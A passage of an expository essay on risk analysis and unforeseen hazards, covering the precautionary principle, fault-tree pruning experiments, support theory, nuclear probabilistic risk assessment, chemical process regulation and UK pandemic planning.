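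The reply works only if a secure option exists. Grant and Quiggin accept that without one, the principle might exclude every decision, as its critics say. At the plant, even the old process may not be secure. Its seals are aging, and a perished seal can cause a surprise even if nobody changes anything. Familiarity is some evidence that an option is secure, but the manager would need to know how long the plant has run in its present condition.

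Climate policy shows how much can depend on which option is judged secure. In *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle*, Quiggin (2013) argues that continuing existing policies is not secure, even though it sounds like the status quo, because the climate may respond to rising emissions in ways nobody has considered, and that the cost of cutting emissions is much better understood. His middle estimate for a 90 per cent cut between 2010 and 2050 is 3 per cent of national income, or about one year's economic growth. He therefore treats stabilising the climate as the secure option. Someone who expected cuts on that scale to cause unforeseen economic harm would disagree, and the precautionary rule can't settle that disagreement, because it applies only after people have agreed which option is free of surprises.

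Quiggin also uses the climate to show what a fallback requires. He estimates that if greenhouse gases stabilised at 450 parts per million and the climate then reacted worse than expected, emergency measures might lower the effective concentration by 50 to 100 parts per million. Such measures could achieve less from a higher starting level, would fail if the surprise were sudden and catastrophic, and might have unforeseen side effects.

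### Favourable surprises

Some surprises are good. An unknown property of the new solvent might make the pipes last longer. A 2 per cent chance each year of saving $200 million this way would exactly cancel the expected cost of an unlisted hazard that was equally likely to cost $200 million. A manager who penalised every unfamiliar option would therefore be biased against such options unless bad surprises outweighed good ones. They probably do at a carefully designed plant, since most departures from a good design make things worse. Grant and Quiggin treat scientific research as a field of favourable surprises, because its purpose is to discover things nobody knew about.

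Their 2014 paper covers both kinds of surprise and derives the precautionary rules from axioms about preferences. It adds two consequences to the known ones, an unforeseen bad one that is worse than anything on the list and an unforeseen good one that is better. The decision maker can't give the chance of a surprise any probability, or even a useful range. The axioms sort the options into three groups:

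- Options that might have the unforeseen bad consequence rank lowest, even if they might also have the good one.
- Options with no unforeseen consequences rank in the middle.
- Options that might have the unforeseen good consequence, but not the bad one, rank highest.

To rank options within a group, the decision maker replaces the unforeseen bad consequence with the worst known one and the unforeseen good consequence with the best known one, then compares the options as usual. If only bad surprises are possible, a decision maker who follows the axioms will choose an option without unforeseen consequences whenever there is one. Grant and Quiggin call this the weak form of the precautionary principle. It allows options that may turn out worse than expected, provided the result stays within the known range.

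The axioms are coherent but very demanding. If the worst known outcome at the plant is a loss of $100 million, any option that might have the unforeseen bad consequence must rank below a guaranteed loss of $100 million, however small the manager thinks the danger is. Few people would accept that ranking for a minor change to a pump. The ranking also ignores favourable surprises whenever a bad one is possible, which would put much research in the lowest group. The modified rule from 2012 is more practical because it allows a surprise to be a small loss.

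Whether the decision maker can change course later also matters. Quiggin argues that if the climate turned out to be less sensitive than expected, having cut emissions would not be very costly, because the unburnt fuel would still be available. Similarly, a manager who rejects the solvent this year can usually adopt it next year and lose only a year's savings, but one who adopts it and contaminates the groundwater can't undo the damage. Precaution is harder to defend when an opportunity rejected now won't come again.

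### Options that may be impossible to rank

Grant and Quiggin argue that there is no fully optimal way to calculate how much longer the engineers should search before the manager decides. People also use a limited model to decide how long to search, so the same problem arises again. To know what a further search would be worth, the manager would have to consider the possibilities that the search is meant to find.

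Their axioms also assume that a person can rank any two options, which is doubtful when the unforeseen part could be large. Suppose the manager can say only that unlisted hazards would add between $0 and $8 million a year to the cost of the new process and nothing to that of the old one. The new process would then cost between $3 million and $11 million, and the old one $5 million. The manager might conclude that the two are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, making the old process $100,000 cheaper would make it the better option, but with such a wide range it clearly doesn't.

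Two options can be compared even when their cost ranges overlap. If unlisted hazards added the same unknown amount to both processes, the old one would cost between $5 million and $13 million and the new one between $3 million and $11 million. The manager wouldn't know the actual cost of either, but could still be sure that the new one was $2 million cheaper. The comparison becomes difficult only when the choice of process changes which unlisted hazards the plant faces, or how likely they are.

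Experience can sometimes narrow the range. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, note that people seem to learn when they are more likely to have overlooked something. In one of their examples, a conservationist could release a moth, hoping it will eat a non-native cactus. She could find out how often earlier insect releases had serious effects that nobody had predicted, just as the manager could review the plant's past modifications.

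To estimate the cost of unforeseen problems with the new solvent, the manager could look at records of earlier solvent changes at similar plants. If the records suggested that such problems add no more than $1.5 million a year, the new process would cost at most $4.5 million a year and the manager should switch. If they suggested at least $3 million, the manager should keep the old process. Records from a few dozen plants would probably provide little evidence about a rare $200 million accident, so the estimated range might well still include $2 million, at which the two processes would cost the same. In that case the manager could start with a pilot project, as the modified rule allows, provided a surprise in the pilot would cost less than the switch is expected to save.

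## Experiments on how people judge missing categories

A manager who adds "all other problems" to a register still has to estimate how likely that category is. Psychologists have studied this judgment by removing major causes from a list and asking people how often something not on the list would be to blame. People raise their estimates far too little, and they assign most of the probability of the removed causes to the causes still listed. This is called the pruning effect because the original experiment cut branches off a fault tree.

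### A car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many delays each branch caused. Their answers had to add up to 100.

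One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a pruned tree with three named branches missing. The instructions told all of them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". If the length of the list made no difference to what people believed, then "all other problems" should have risen by exactly the share of the missing branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

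| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
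| *All other problems, with full adjustment* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

The first pruned tree lacked branches worth 39 percentage points, and participants assigned only 6.2 of those points, or 16 per cent, to "all other problems". Participants given the second pruned tree assigned 28 per cent of the missing share to that category.

The students with the first pruned tree answered almost as if the missing branches didn't exist. Deleting those branches from the full tree and scaling up the remaining figures to total 100 gives 43.2 per cent for the battery, 31.6 for fuel, 12.4 for the engine and 12.8 for everything else. The students' answers were all within two points of these figures. The students with the second tree made some allowance for the missing branches, since they gave "all other problems" 22.7 per cent and the same calculation gives 16.7.

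The researchers repeated the study with professional car mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. The answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree implied that "all other problems" should get 44.1 per cent on the first pruned tree. The 16 who saw the pruned tree gave that category 21.5 per cent, less than half of what it should have had. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because about 41 per cent of the missing share reached the right category, compared with 16 per cent for students who saw the same tree. The groups were small, though, so chance could explain part of that difference.

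A second study found the same effect. More worryingly, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. A plant manager with a short register could therefore blame too few accidents on unlisted causes and expect too few accidents overall.

The researchers compared the groups' answers with one another, not with garage records of why cars had failed to start. The experiment can therefore show that the answers to the full and pruned trees are inconsistent, but not which are closer to the truth. The students with the full tree may have overestimated the branches missing from the pruned tree.

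### Availability, ambiguity and credibility

The original researchers summed up their explanation as "out of sight, out of mind". People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The label "ignition system" may remind someone of a worn spark plug, but "all other problems" doesn't bring any specific fault to mind.

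Slovic and colleagues describe separate evidence that people judge this way. They asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to estimate how many people die each year from 41 causes. Participants thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, which actually killed about 11 times as many. A study of two newspapers found three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Among equally common causes, people gave higher estimates for those the newspapers reported more. The researchers note that this doesn't prove the newspapers caused the errors, since public interest may also influence what newspapers print.

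The pruning effect has at least two other possible explanations. First, people may be unsure where a cause belongs. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, someone might put a corroded starter cable under "battery", which would raise the battery's share even though the person had forgotten nothing. Second, people may trust that whoever drew the tree was competent and would have named any major cause, so they infer that anything missing must be minor. That would be sensible reasoning from a misleading list, and readers make the same inference from the mathematics teacher's letter that praises only a pupil's punctuality.

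Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested the three explanations against one another. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, isolated availability by observing which causes people thought of, and assessed ambiguity by observing how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse wherever the tree's designers couldn't remove it from the causes or the categories. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible tree should contain, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimation to credibility.

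That result makes it less plausible that the students were sensibly relying on an authoritative list. It is weaker evidence about a manager, who knows that professional engineers spent weeks on the register and may trust it more than participants trust the story they are given in an experiment. The manager could then underestimate line 26 both because the missing hazards don't come to mind and because the engineers seem reliable.

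If availability causes the pruning effect, thinking of more examples should reduce it. *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (Dubé-Rioux and Russo, 1988) reports that managers showed the effect, and that it shrank when they generated further causes. This suggests the plant should have everyone who uses the register write down some unlisted hazards before estimating the weight of line 26.

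Later work suggests that asking people to think of more causes can backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), Ofir had some people give more reasons for a failure than others. Those asked for more found the task harder and then gave "all other problems" a *smaller* share, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many other problems to find. In two further experiments, this effect depended on expertise. People who knew little about the subject relied on how easy it felt to recall causes, whereas people who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled.

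It probably makes sense to ask an experienced operator for a long list of further hazards but a new recruit for only two or three, because a recruit who struggles to reach ten may conclude that the engineers found nearly everything. In Ofir's first experiment, more knowledgeable people were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

The missing causes in the car experiments were also ordinary ones. Most drivers have heard of ignition trouble and would presumably have agreed that it can stop a car from starting. They were aware of it in the economists' sense but failed to think of it when it mattered. Prompting cannot make people recall a kind of fault they have never heard of, so the experiments probably understate how badly people allow for hazards that are entirely new to them.

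The participants were also working from someone else's list, whereas the engineers at the plant built their own. Building the list could have made the engineers better or worse at estimating what was missing from it. Weeks of searching may have taught them how many odd faults a plant can have. But a team that builds a list from memory will tend to leave off the hazards its members don't think of, and they still won't think of those hazards when they estimate what they have missed.

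### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) offered a more general account in *Support Theory*. In ordinary probability theory, two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. In support theory, people judge the description, so a change of wording can change the answer. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is:

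P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997). If A covers exactly the same cases as two more specific possibilities, A₁ and A₂, that can't both happen, then in the revised theory:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In the first step, spelling out the contents of a category can increase its support, because the details remind people of cases they would have overlooked or make those cases more vivid. In the second, support can increase again when people judge each part separately. In the 1994 version the last two quantities were equal, so only the first step could raise support. Suppose "a fire next year" has a support of 3 in the manager's mind and "no fire next year" has a support of 7, so the judged probability of a fire is 30 per cent. If the manager judges electrical fires, solvent fires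 and other fires separately, their supports might be 2, 1.5 and 1. The total support for a fire is then 4.5, and its judged probability rises to 4.5 / 11.5, or 39 per cent, although the manager has learned nothing new about fires.

Psychologists call naming the parts of a category separately "unpacking", and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes it as long known to raise the category's judged probability. Pruning a fault tree does the reverse by combining several named branches into "all other problems", a description that brings little evidence to mind.

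Some versions of the car experiment also tested unpacking by splitting one branch into two, or merging two into one, while still listing all the specific faults. People blamed the same set of faults for about 30 per cent more failures when it appeared as two branches. But Fischhoff and colleagues report that adding detail to a branch had only a small effect. These results fit the second step of the theory better than the first, since judging the parts separately mattered much more than seeing them spelled out.

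The 30 per cent figure gives a rough estimate of how much of the pruning effect comes from packing alone. Each pruned tree combines four of the original categories into one, which is like merging pairs of branches twice. If each merger divides the judged share by 1.3, the full adjustment for the first pruned tree falls from 46.8 per cent to about 28, and the students gave 14. For the second tree it falls from 61.1 to 36, and the students gave 23. For the mechanics it falls from 44.1 to 26, not far above the 21.5 they gave.

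By this estimate, packing explains somewhat more than half of the students' shortfall and about four fifths of the mechanics'. Forgetting the hidden causes could explain the rest. The estimate is inexact because it applies a finding about pairs of visible branches to groups of four. Still, it suggests that the full tree's answers are not a neutral standard, and that the mechanics may have forgotten much less than the raw figures imply.

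### How a longer list can mislead

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see and then adjust too little for what they know about each one. Their answers therefore depend on how somebody divided up the possibilities, which researchers call partition dependence. This is a reason to be cautious about making a register as long and detailed as possible.

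A simple version of the idea treats each answer as a compromise. If a person really believes that a category has probability b, and the list has n categories, then:

judged probability = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × b

Here λ runs from 0, for someone who ignores the list's layout, to 1, for someone who divides everything equally. Suppose the manager believes that fires cause 20 per cent of accidents, and λ is a half. If fire is one of four categories, the manager's answer is 22.5 per cent. If it is one of ten, the answer is 15 per cent. If someone then splits fire into five categories, making 14 in all, the answers for those five add up to 28 per cent.

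This tendency would also contribute to the pruning effect, but it can't explain all of it. Someone who divided everything equally would give the four combined categories 57 per cent (4/7) of the full tree and 25 per cent of the pruned one, a drop of 32 points. That is the largest drop the formula allows. The students' answers dropped by 33 points for one pruned tree and 38 for the other, even though the students didn't divide everything equally. On the full tree, they gave the battery about five times as much as mischief.

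Partition dependence particularly affects the catch-all. An equal share for line 26 of the register is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent. If the clerk breaks the 25 named hazards into 100 more detailed entries, an equal share for "all other problems" falls to about 1 per cent. The catch-all then looks less important, even though the engineers have found no new hazards. A company could make a regulator worry less about unlisted hazards by listing every pump separately.

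A long list can also make the listed hazards look worse than they are. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a plan to bury nuclear waste in salt by explaining why each possible kind of leak is improbable. Listeners might leave thinking they had never realised so many things could go wrong. Similarly, leading researchers on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) raised the remote risk that new organisms could escape from laboratories. They quickly regretted it when people in the public debate forgot how hypothetical the danger was.

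Shortening the list again doesn't solve the problem, because no number of categories is neutral. The manager could reduce the register to two lines, "a listed hazard" and "an unlisted hazard", but an equal split would then give unlisted hazards 50 per cent. It is better to ask the engineers the question in both forms. If they give unlisted hazards 3 per cent on the long register and 30 per cent on the two-line version, their estimates depend heavily on the layout, and the manager should rely on incident records instead.

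### Confidence in one's own judgement

Slovic and colleagues report several experiments that suggest people don't reliably notice when their judgements are shaky. In one, 66 people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99 per cent of the time, but they were right 73 per cent of the time. At odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 per cent of the time. A 20-minute lecture on odds and probability improved a second group's answers only somewhat. Most participants in these studies were eager to bet money on their odds, and lost, so the errors weren't just carelessness.

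Experts did no better in a test by Hynes and Vanmarcke, which Slovic and colleagues also describe. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. If the ranges had been that reliable and the errors independent, all seven would miss less than 1 per cent of the time. But the engineers were predicting the same embankment, so their errors were probably not independent, and one unusual site can't show how well they usually judge.

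None of these people was estimating whether a list was complete, but the researchers thought a key part of the problem was that people don't realise how shaky the assumptions behind their knowledge are. An engineer who feels 99 per cent sure that the register is complete relies on one such assumption, that any other hazard would have come to mind.

### Beliefs after an unforeseen event

The pruning experiments measure how much probability people assign to unlisted possibilities. Other experiments examine how people respond after something unforeseen happens. Under reverse Bayesianism, the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same.

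This is awkward to test because asking participants beforehand how likely an event is makes them aware of it. The experiment has to introduce the event without warning and compare only their beliefs about the other events before and after. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues did this in two experiments, reported in *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (2020). They found no systematic departure from the rule, although participants violated ordinary Bayesian updating in well-known ways.

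The result is some evidence that people follow the rule, but its strength depends on the experiment's power to detect departures from it. The result also doesn't address Steele and Stefánsson's objection that some discoveries *should* change the old ratios. In such a case, people who followed the rule and kept the ratios fixed would be making a mistake.

The fault-tree experiments are only loosely comparable, because their participants didn't discover anything and different people saw each tree. Students blamed the battery 1.4 times as often as the fuel system on both the full tree and the first pruned one. But for the mechanics, that ratio was 4.3 on the full tree and 2.1 on the pruned one, and the students' ratio of starting to ignition problems fell from 1.4 to 1.0 when the other branches were removed. Even stable ratios didn't prevent the pruning effect, since the students with the first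 pruned tree kept the ratios almost perfectly and still gave the catch-all less than a third of its proper share.

### Tests on language models

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, by Zhu and Griffiths, found that language models' judgements often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), compared OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 with a large set of human answers and found the model more consistent than people. One check was whether the probabilities given for an event and its opposite added up to 100 per cent.

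*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* applied a related check to the words that 19 models use for probability. If a model uses "likely" to mean 80 per cent, it should use "unlikely" to mean 20 per cent. The study compares the gaps it measured to the unpacking effect, but notes that the mechanism differs because nobody divided an event into parts.

These studies test whether a set of probabilities is consistent, and a person or model can pass such a test without allowing for anything that is missing. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a system that assigns each of three labels a probability of one third. Its answers satisfy every rule in the test but contain no information about the question. The students' answers to the pruned trees also added up to 100, as the instructions required, so the researchers could detect the problem only by comparing them with the answers of people who had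 seen the full tree. A test of the pruning effect in a language model would need the same design, with the full and pruned trees in separate conversations so that the model couldn't get the missing branches from the full tree.

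## Expert hazard analyses and official lists compared with later events

The fault-tree experiments tested people's answers only against one another. Real hazard lists can be checked against later accidents, which is a harder test. Nuclear engineers, chemical regulators, health planners and treaty negotiators have written lists that others relied on for years. Later events exposed gaps in each of them, but often someone had already known about the missing hazard.

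### Nuclear risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a list. An analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what damage it would do. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), and the risk is the whole set of N triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan and Garrick prefer to define risk as a list of scenarios. The more common definition, probability times consequence, treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as equal if the two products match. Under their definition, leaving out a scenario leaves out part of the risk. They imagine a critic who points out that the real list is infinite and every analysis is finite, and who worries only about the scenarios nobody has thought of.

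Their first reply is that the critic can't use this to argue against building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. As with the two chemical processes, this reply works only if the alternatives are about equally exposed to unlisted hazards. A gas-fired power station can also have unforeseen accidents, but it contains no radioactive fuel, so the worst of them would probably be less severe.

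They also propose adding a category, s_(N+1), for every scenario not already on the list. They admit that this looks like a logical trick, but argue that it turns an emotional question into a quantitative one about how much probability to assign to the category. Analysts always know that no scenario in the category has happened yet, because they would have listed any that had. They can use Bayes' theorem to combine this evidence with their prior beliefs.

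A clean record is weak evidence when accidents are rare. By 1975 American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting their fuel. By the rule of three, that limits the chance of a meltdown to at most 1.5 per cent per reactor-year. Showing that unlisted causes add less than 1 in 20,000 to that chance would take 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, about three times what all the world's power reactors have accumulated.

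The "other" category is also guaranteed a clean record if analysts add each new kind of accident to the list. Even if a new kind happened every ten years, anyone who checked would find no accidents in the category, just as they would if new kinds never occurred. Counting how often an accident has forced analysts to add an entry would be more informative, much as the Good-Turing method counts types seen for the first time. Analysts also need to estimate the damage that an unlisted scenario would do, but Kaplan and Garrick show only how to estimate its frequency.

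*Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) treats finding scenarios as a distinct part of quantitative risk assessment and refines the 1981 definition.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The critic was criticizing the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over from its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people, who spent three years and $4 million on it. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the American Nuclear Society, calls it the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind. Before the study began, an official named Hanauer wondered whether they dared attempt it "till we really know how".

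The team made its list by working backwards from the harm. They identified every significant source of radioactivity at a plant and concluded that a large release could happen only if the reactor's fuel melted. They found that fuel could melt if the reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling failed, or if something required a shutdown and the systems that stop the reactor or remove its remaining heat failed. They used event trees to trace what could follow each initial failure, depending on which safety systems worked, and fault trees to estimate how often each system would fail. The team screened thousands of possible accidents this way.

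This method is better than asking experts what worries them, because backup cooling, like the chemical plant's relief valve, may work against a cause nobody imagined. But it is less reliable for estimating how often fuel will melt, because an unforeseen cause can disable the main system and its backup together.

The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. They acknowledged that nobody could prove they had included every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one "which would significantly change the overall risk".

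Congressman Morris Udall complained to the NRC about the study, especially its executive summary. The NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, but found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. They couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low.

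The reviewers considered mathematical completeness impossible and thought analysts should instead show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to risk. They called an omission significant if it would at least double the overall risk. By that standard, omitting a single accident can make an analysis inadequate, even though a good analysis can omit thousands of possible accidents.

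The reviewers disagreed about whether the study had met that standard. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Others pointed out that analysts had found no new accident sequence since 1975 that would double or triple the risk. They also argued that if unidentified accidents were common, warning signs should have begun to appear in the several hundred years that reactors had run in total. The only possible one was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. These reviewers concluded that unidentified sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Another reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

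Several of the reviewers' doubts concerned hazards that the team knew about. The study had considered earthquakes and judged their contribution negligible, but the reviewers weren't convinced. They felt the same about fires and about accidents that people start. They also noted an error that adding more scenarios would not have corrected. The team had studied only two reactors in detail before applying the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated chance of a certain kind of core melt by a factor of ten, and many other reactors didn't have it.

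Some omissions made the estimate too high. The study had no way to account for operators adapting during an accident, as they did at Browns Ferry. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compares the Lewis findings with reviews from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. It argues that the study's figures were probably too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. The institute had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Lewis and colleagues had not ruled it out.

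In January 1979, the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The staff could still use the study's methods to compare designs or decide which accidents mattered most. When comparing nuclear power with other dangers, they had to mention how hard it is to be confident in an estimate far below what experience has confirmed.

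Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. According to Lewis and colleagues, the study had already identified small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, but the NRC had not adequately reflected this in its research and regulation.

### What the regulator does about omissions

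The NRC now calls this problem completeness uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes risks that analysts knowingly leave out of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) from risks they don't know about. For example, an operator may have no earthquake model, or may have decided that fires caused by earthquakes are too rare to justify modelling. Analysts also usually leave out the effects of ageing equipment and company organisation, because they don't agree on how to model them.

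If an operator knows that its model leaves something out, it can extend the model or show that the missing part is too small to affect the decision. For example, engineers at a nuclear plant with no earthquake model could assume that any earthquake strong enough to damage safety equipment would melt the core. If such earthquakes strike the site once in 500,000 years, they add at most two in a million to the yearly chance of a meltdown. The engineers don't need a detailed model because the assumption is deliberately pessimistic.

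They can do this calculation only because they have thought of earthquakes. For unknown omissions, Drouin and colleagues turn to other methods, such as safety margins, which make equipment stronger than the expected accidents require. They also recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action, so that the operator can respond if the plant behaves worse than predicted. Safety margins have limits, since a thicker pipe doesn't help if seawater floods the pumps.

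The NRC published the first version of its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* in 2009 and revised it in 2017. The 2017 revision was still the latest version in August 2026.

Thirty-seven years after he and Kaplan proposed the "other" category, Garrick (2018) wrote in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* that incompleteness is the criticism of risk analysis that stands out over all others. He attributes it more to choice than to ignorance, saying that engineers know how to do more complete assessments but don't do them because the regulations don't require it. He wants assessments to cover land contamination, sabotage, accidents at several reactors on one site, and how operators could recover if roads and power lines failed. He traces the loss of heat removal at one reactor at Fukushima, Japan, after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, to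 a failure to understand how its valves would behave under degraded conditions.

### Predicted and observed rates of core damage

Engineers can estimate the rate of core damage in two ways, which Apostolakis (2014) contrasts in *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk he gave as an NRC commissioner. Global statistics count past accidents at whole plants, while probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines identified scenarios with data on individual components. Only the global count includes accidents that no analyst foresaw, but it is based on few accidents, at reactors of very different designs.

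The answer depends heavily on which accidents one counts. A broad count gives eight cases of core damage in the world's first 15,000 or so reactor-years. A narrower one includes only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima. The same tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so they could also be counted as one event. A test of the 1975 estimate might include only American water-cooled reactors, the kind the study covered. Those reactors have had one meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years.

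| What is counted | Cases | Observed rate per reactor-year | Cases expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least that many cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All core damage worldwide, broad count | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.75 | about 1 in 800,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.1% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one event | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.75 | 4% |
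| American water-cooled reactors | 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.2 | 18% |

The last column assumes that accidents are independent and that every reactor has the same risk. The 1975 figure is far too low if applied to all the world's reactors, though one meltdown is not very surprising if only American plants are counted. But the team never claimed to describe Soviet reactors, and counting only American plants leaves out Fukushima, whose reactors had an American boiling-water design. A fair test probably lies between these extremes, and the evidence there suggests that the estimate was too low but doesn't show by how much.

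Critics of nuclear power draw a stronger conclusion. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the campaign group WISE International, cites Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who report that statistical studies of past accidents have almost universally found that PRA underestimates the risk. It also quotes the reactor builder Areva's prediction that each reactor of a new design would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million years. The record of older reactors can't directly refute this prediction, because a new design may be safer, and some statistical work suggests that Western plants have become much safer since Three Mile Island. Experience can't confirm the prediction either, because that would take nearly five million reactor-years without an accident.

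With a prediction this low, even a small doubt about completeness can outweigh everything in the model. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysts missed something that makes the true rate 1 in 10,000. That possibility adds one in a million to the average, raising it from 1 in 1.6 million to about 1 in 620,000. Even if the engineers halved every failure rate in the model, the average would still be higher than the original prediction.

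Near misses provide more data than meltdowns. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes how analysts can use a plant's risk model to judge the significance of a real event, such as the discovery that an emergency pump has been broken for months. A 1982 NRC report did this for 52 significant events from 1969 to 1979. A near miss can reveal a missing scenario before anyone is hurt, but only if the operator reports it and someone recognises what it could have led to.

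### Process plants

Chemical engineers have alternatives to the HAZOP study. In failure mode and effects analysis, they start by examining how each component could fail. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with commands that would be unsafe in some situations, so it can find accidents in which every component works as designed.

Researchers can compare two hazard analysis methods by applying both to the same system and pooling the hazards they find. This can show that the methods complement each other, but a method's share of the pooled list overstates its recall if both methods missed some hazards.

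Accidents provide a more independent test of official lists. The 1992 US federal rule that made process hazard analysis compulsory applies to flammable materials and to a list of more than 130 named chemicals. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board reviewed 167 serious incidents from 1980 to 2001 that involved uncontrolled chemical reactions. More than half involved chemicals that federal process-safety rules didn't cover.

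The main fault was how the regulator had chosen reactive chemicals for the list. It relied on ratings of how unstable each substance is, but many substances are stable until they get too hot or come into contact with another substance. Only about a tenth of the incidents involved chemicals with either of the two highest ratings. The board found that published literature already described the hazard in more than 90 per cent of the cases it analysed.

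Even a notorious hazard can be missing from an official list. Ammonium nitrate killed more than 500 people in an explosion at Texas City in 1947. In 2013 it exploded at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, and killed 15. Ammonium nitrate was on neither the workplace regulator's list of highly hazardous chemicals nor the environmental regulator's list for accident prevention.

The safety board recommended broader coverage of reactive hazards. Other laws already cover more than named chemicals. Under the US Clean Air Act, companies that handle listed substances "or any other extremely hazardous substance" have a general duty to identify the hazards of an accidental release and run a safe plant. European law on major accidents covers categories, such as explosive or acutely toxic substances, as well as named substances, so it can apply to a new chemical without being amended. Both approaches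 make listing less important, but somebody still has to recognise that an unlisted chemical is dangerous.

### Pandemic planning

The British government keeps a register of national risks and bases its emergency plans on a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each. The 2017 public version warned that pandemic influenza could make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It listed new infectious diseases separately and suggested that one might cause several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

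The register therefore included a new infectious disease, but its worst case was thousands of times too small. A reader who checked only whether the register covered new diseases would not have noticed that it left out one that spreads as widely as influenza.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza and contained little on mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. The inquiry criticised the government for relying on a single scenario and for planning to cope with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread.

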